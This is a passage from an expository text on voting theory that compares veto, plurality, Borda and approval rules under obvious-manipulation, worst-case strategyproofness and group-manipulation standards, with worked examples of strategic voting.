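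Veto is obviously manipulable exactly when the number of voters *n* is at most *m* − 2, where *m* is the number of candidates. Aziz and Lam show more generally that the *k*-approval rule is obviously manipulable exactly when *n* ≤ (*m* − 2)/(*m* − *k*), and veto is the case *k* = *m* − 1.

When a small committee uses veto voting to choose among many candidates, a member can sometimes improve her worst case by lying, even if she knows nothing about how her colleagues will vote. Suppose three members are awarding a prize to one of five candidates. Each member rejects one candidate, the candidate with the fewest rejections wins, and ties go to the oldest. From oldest to youngest, the candidates are D, A, B, C, E. One member ranks them A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst. Three rejections leave at least two candidates with none, and the oldest of these wins, so E can never win. If the member honestly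 rejects E, D wins unless a colleague rejects D. If she rejects D instead, the worst possible winner is C, whom she prefers to D. C wins only if her colleagues reject A and B.

Obvious manipulations are common when there are many candidates. In Aziz and Lam's simulations of veto with three voters, 61% of possible rankings allowed one with 21 candidates, and 65% did with 30. But the problem disappears under veto once there are nearly as many voters as candidates. In an ordinary public election, none of these rules is obviously manipulable, so the standard is of little use for choosing between them. Even plurality meets it, though Aziz and Lam note that people generally consider plurality one of the easiest rules to manipulate.

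### Voters who expect the worst

Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, argues that ruling out only obvious manipulations is too weak a standard because real voters see opinion polls and prediction markets. The paper proposes worst-case strategyproofness, which concerns voters who expect the worst and try to avert it. It requires that whenever the other ballots give a voter the worst result she could get by voting honestly, no false ballot would give her a better result against those same ballots. Whether a manipulation is obvious depends instead on the false ballot's own worst case, which may arise when the others vote quite differently.

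Ikeda cites some evidence that this kind of manipulation matters. In experiments on the Borda rule by Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe, voters with imperfect information misreported more often to avoid their worst result than to bring about one they preferred.

Veto does best by this standard. With a fixed tie-break order and *m* ≥ 3 candidates, it is worst-case strategyproof exactly when the number of voters *n* is at least 2*m* − 1, so three candidates require at least five voters and five candidates require at least nine.

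Suppose a voter rejects her last choice, C. If there are at least 2(*m* − 1) other voters, they can reject every candidate except C at least twice. C then wins with a single rejection, which is the worst result the voter can face. A false ballot would move her rejection from C to one of C's rivals, which only strengthens C, so it cannot protect her from that result.

With fewer voters, the candidate a voter rejects may be unable to win, and her worst possible result is then a win for someone she has not rejected. Suppose there are four voters and three candidates, ties go to A before B and B before C, and one voter ranks B, A, C. If she rejects C, then C can win only if A and B get at least two rejections each, and the other three voters have only three rejections between them. Her worst result is therefore A, who wins, for example, if everybody rejects C. In that case she could elect B by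 rejecting A instead.

Under plurality, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences, in any electorate of three or more voters. For example, in a nine-voter election where ties go to A, A and C might have four votes each before the last voter chooses. If she ranks B first, C second and A third, voting for B elects A, her last choice, but voting for C elects C.

Ikeda proves more generally that, for tops-only rules, worst-case strategyproofness is equivalent to full strategyproofness. Suppose a voter can gain by lying under such a rule. We can move the honest winner to the bottom of her ranking without changing her first choice, so the honest result stays the same. It is now her worst result, and the same lie still avoids it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore leaves only dictatorships. Plurality satisfies the condition only when there are two voters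 and the tie-break always picks the same voter's favourite when they disagree, which makes that voter a dictator. Ikeda's theorem also covers plurality with tie-breaks that depend on lower places in the rankings.

Borda and Dowdall fail whenever there are at least two voters. The following election shows why most scoring rules fail. Let three voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A, and three rank C, A, B. All candidates tie under the vector (1, *t*, 0). Suppose the tie-break elects A, the last choice of the second group. If one member of that group swaps B and C, C gains 1 − *t* points and A gains none. C then wins whenever *t* is below 1, so only veto, where *t* = 1, prevents this manipulation in this election. If the tie-break elects B or C, a member of another group can do the same.

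Ikeda's general theorem shows that, with *m* candidates and at least *m* voters, veto is the only scoring rule with a fixed tie-break order that can be worst-case strategyproof. Veto has this property when there are at least 2*m* − 1 voters, but no such rule has it with *m* to 2*m* − 2 voters.

| Rule | No obvious manipulation, *n* ≥ 3 | Worst-case strategyproof, *n* ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Always | Never |
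| Borda and Dowdall | Always | Never |
| Veto | *n* ≥ *m* − 1 | *n* ≥ 2*m* − 1 |

The two standards thus rank the rules in opposite orders. Ikeda presents the result for veto as partly overcoming the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility. That description is fair only if preventing one's worst result is the manipulation that matters most. In the earlier five-voter example, the voter who ranked A, B, C gained by rejecting B. Veto is worst-case strategyproof with five voters and three candidates, but it still permits this lie because B was her second choice, not her last. When C does win, the guarantee means only that lying would not help such a voter.

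Ikeda does not consider approval ballots, but the same reasoning applies to a voter who approves everyone except her last choice. If that candidate wins anyway, dropping an approval could only have weakened the winner's rivals. A voter who approved only her favourite, however, might have stopped her last choice by also approving someone else.

### What is obvious to a group

A single voter has so little influence that many rules easily pass the test of obvious manipulation. Arribillaga and colleagues extend the test to groups whose members know each other's preferences but not how outsiders will vote. A joint misreport is obvious if it rules out a result that every member ranks below every result still possible, or makes possible a result that every member ranks above every result possible under honest reporting.

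The plurality manipulation in the nine-voter election is of this kind. The two B voters and the three C voters all rank A last. If they vote honestly, the other four voters can elect A, but if all five vote for C, C is certain to win. The three C voters don't need to change their ballots because, under the definition, some members of the group can vote honestly as their part of the agreement.

Arribillaga and colleagues show that the smallest group with an obvious manipulation under plurality has half the voters, rounded up, or five out of nine. They also prove that when there are at least three candidates, a tops-only rule is free of obvious group manipulations only if it is dictatorial. Any rule that satisfies the majority criterion is also open to obvious group manipulations when there are at least three voters and at least three candidates, except possibly with exactly four voters and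 three candidates.

In that exceptional case, the rule with vector (1, *t*, 0) is immune exactly when *t* is at least 1/2 and below 2/3. This range includes Borda (*t* = 1/2) but not plurality (*t* = 0) or veto (*t* = 1).

Large groups can also find obvious manipulations under veto. Suppose seven of nine voters rank A first, B second and C last. If all seven reject C, the other two can elect B by rejecting A. If four of the seven lie and reject B while three reject C, A wins even if the other two reject her, so the lie again replaces the group's second choice with its first.

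### Cautious voters and demanding voters

Two older results characterize veto and plurality using assumptions about how voters behave. In both, a voter knows nothing about the other voters' preferences and judges each possible ballot by the outcomes it might lead to.

Barberà and Dutta (1982), in *Implementability via protective equilibria*, assume that voters are cautious: they consider the worst results first and want as few combinations of other ballots as possible to produce them. Merlin and Naeve (2000), in *Implementation of Social Choice Functions via Demanding Equilibria*, study the opposite case, a demanding voter who tries to maximize her chances of getting her favourite. They ask when a rule implements itself, meaning that demanding voters, voting under the rule, produce the winner it would select from their true preferences.

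Under veto, an honest ballot suits a cautious voter, who wants to keep her least favourite candidate from winning. If that candidate is C, rejecting C protects her against C better than any other ballot. Under plurality she could oppose C by voting for A or for B, and each vote stops C in some cases where the other doesn't. An honest plurality ballot suits a demanding voter, who wants her favourite to win. If her favourite is A, voting for A helps in every close race A is in. Under veto she could help A by rejecting B or C, and neither is better in all cases.

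The characterizations that go with these assumptions use parts of a condition called Maskin monotonicity. It requires that a winner still win after a voter changes her ballot, provided the winner is still above everyone she was above before. As Merlin recounts, Barberà and Dutta noticed that this condition splits into three:

- Monotonicity: a winner who rises on a ballot, while the others keep their order, still wins.
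- Top-invariance: a winner still wins if a voter reorders the candidates above her.
- Bottom-invariance: a winner still wins if a voter reorders the candidates below her.

Anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, monotonicity and top-invariance characterize veto. Replacing top-invariance with bottom-invariance gives plurality. The names are easy to mix up because the condition about the top of the ballot leads to the rule that depends only on the bottom. Merlin credits the first theorem to Barberà and Dutta, who put it in an appendix, and the second to Merlin and Naeve. As Merlin states them, both theorems need a further condition to exclude the rule that always declares a tie, since that rule also satisfies all the axioms.

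The proofs can use the same three-voter cycle as those for bottoms-only and tops-only. When the first voter changes A, B, C to B, A, C, top-invariance requires only that C still win, but this is enough to show that first and second place are worth the same number of points. When she instead changes to A, C, B, bottom-invariance requires that A still win, so second and third place must be worth the same. Monotonicity then ensures that a lower place is never worth more than a higher one.

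These conditions are weaker than bottoms-only and tops-only. For example, the rule that elects every candidate who is not Pareto dominated satisfies both invariance conditions, although its result depends on whole rankings. This rule violates reinforcement.

Top-invariance is also easier to defend than bottoms-only, because it blocks a recognizable manipulation, in which voters defeat a candidate by reordering the ones they like better. The two B voters do this to A under plurality when they switch from B, C, A to C, B, A. The appeal of bottom-invariance is that a voter whose favourite is winning cannot accidentally defeat her by reordering the other candidates. This can happen under veto. If A, B and C are each ranked last by one voter, all three win. If the voter who ranks them A, B, C switches to A, C, B, then C wins alone.

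Both behavioural assumptions are strong. A demanding voter sticks to her favourite however poor that candidate's chances, so the two B voters would still vote for B after seeing a poll that put B last. A cautious voter guards against her last choice even if that candidate is certain to lose. Such behaviour is plausible when people vote once, in secret and without polls, but much less so in a national election. The experiments that Ikeda cites provide some support for the assumption that voters are cautious, though Ikeda's own voters, unlike Barberà and Dutta's, have an idea of who is winning.

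Under approval voting, a demanding voter approves only her favourite, because approving anyone else could make her favourite lose. A cautious voter approves everyone except her last choice. If all nine voters in the example are demanding, A, B and C get 4, 2 and 3 approvals, and A wins, as under plurality. If all are cautious, they get 4, 9 and 5, and B wins, as under veto. C wins with the original ballots because the A and C voters approve only their favourites, while the two B voters approve both B and C.
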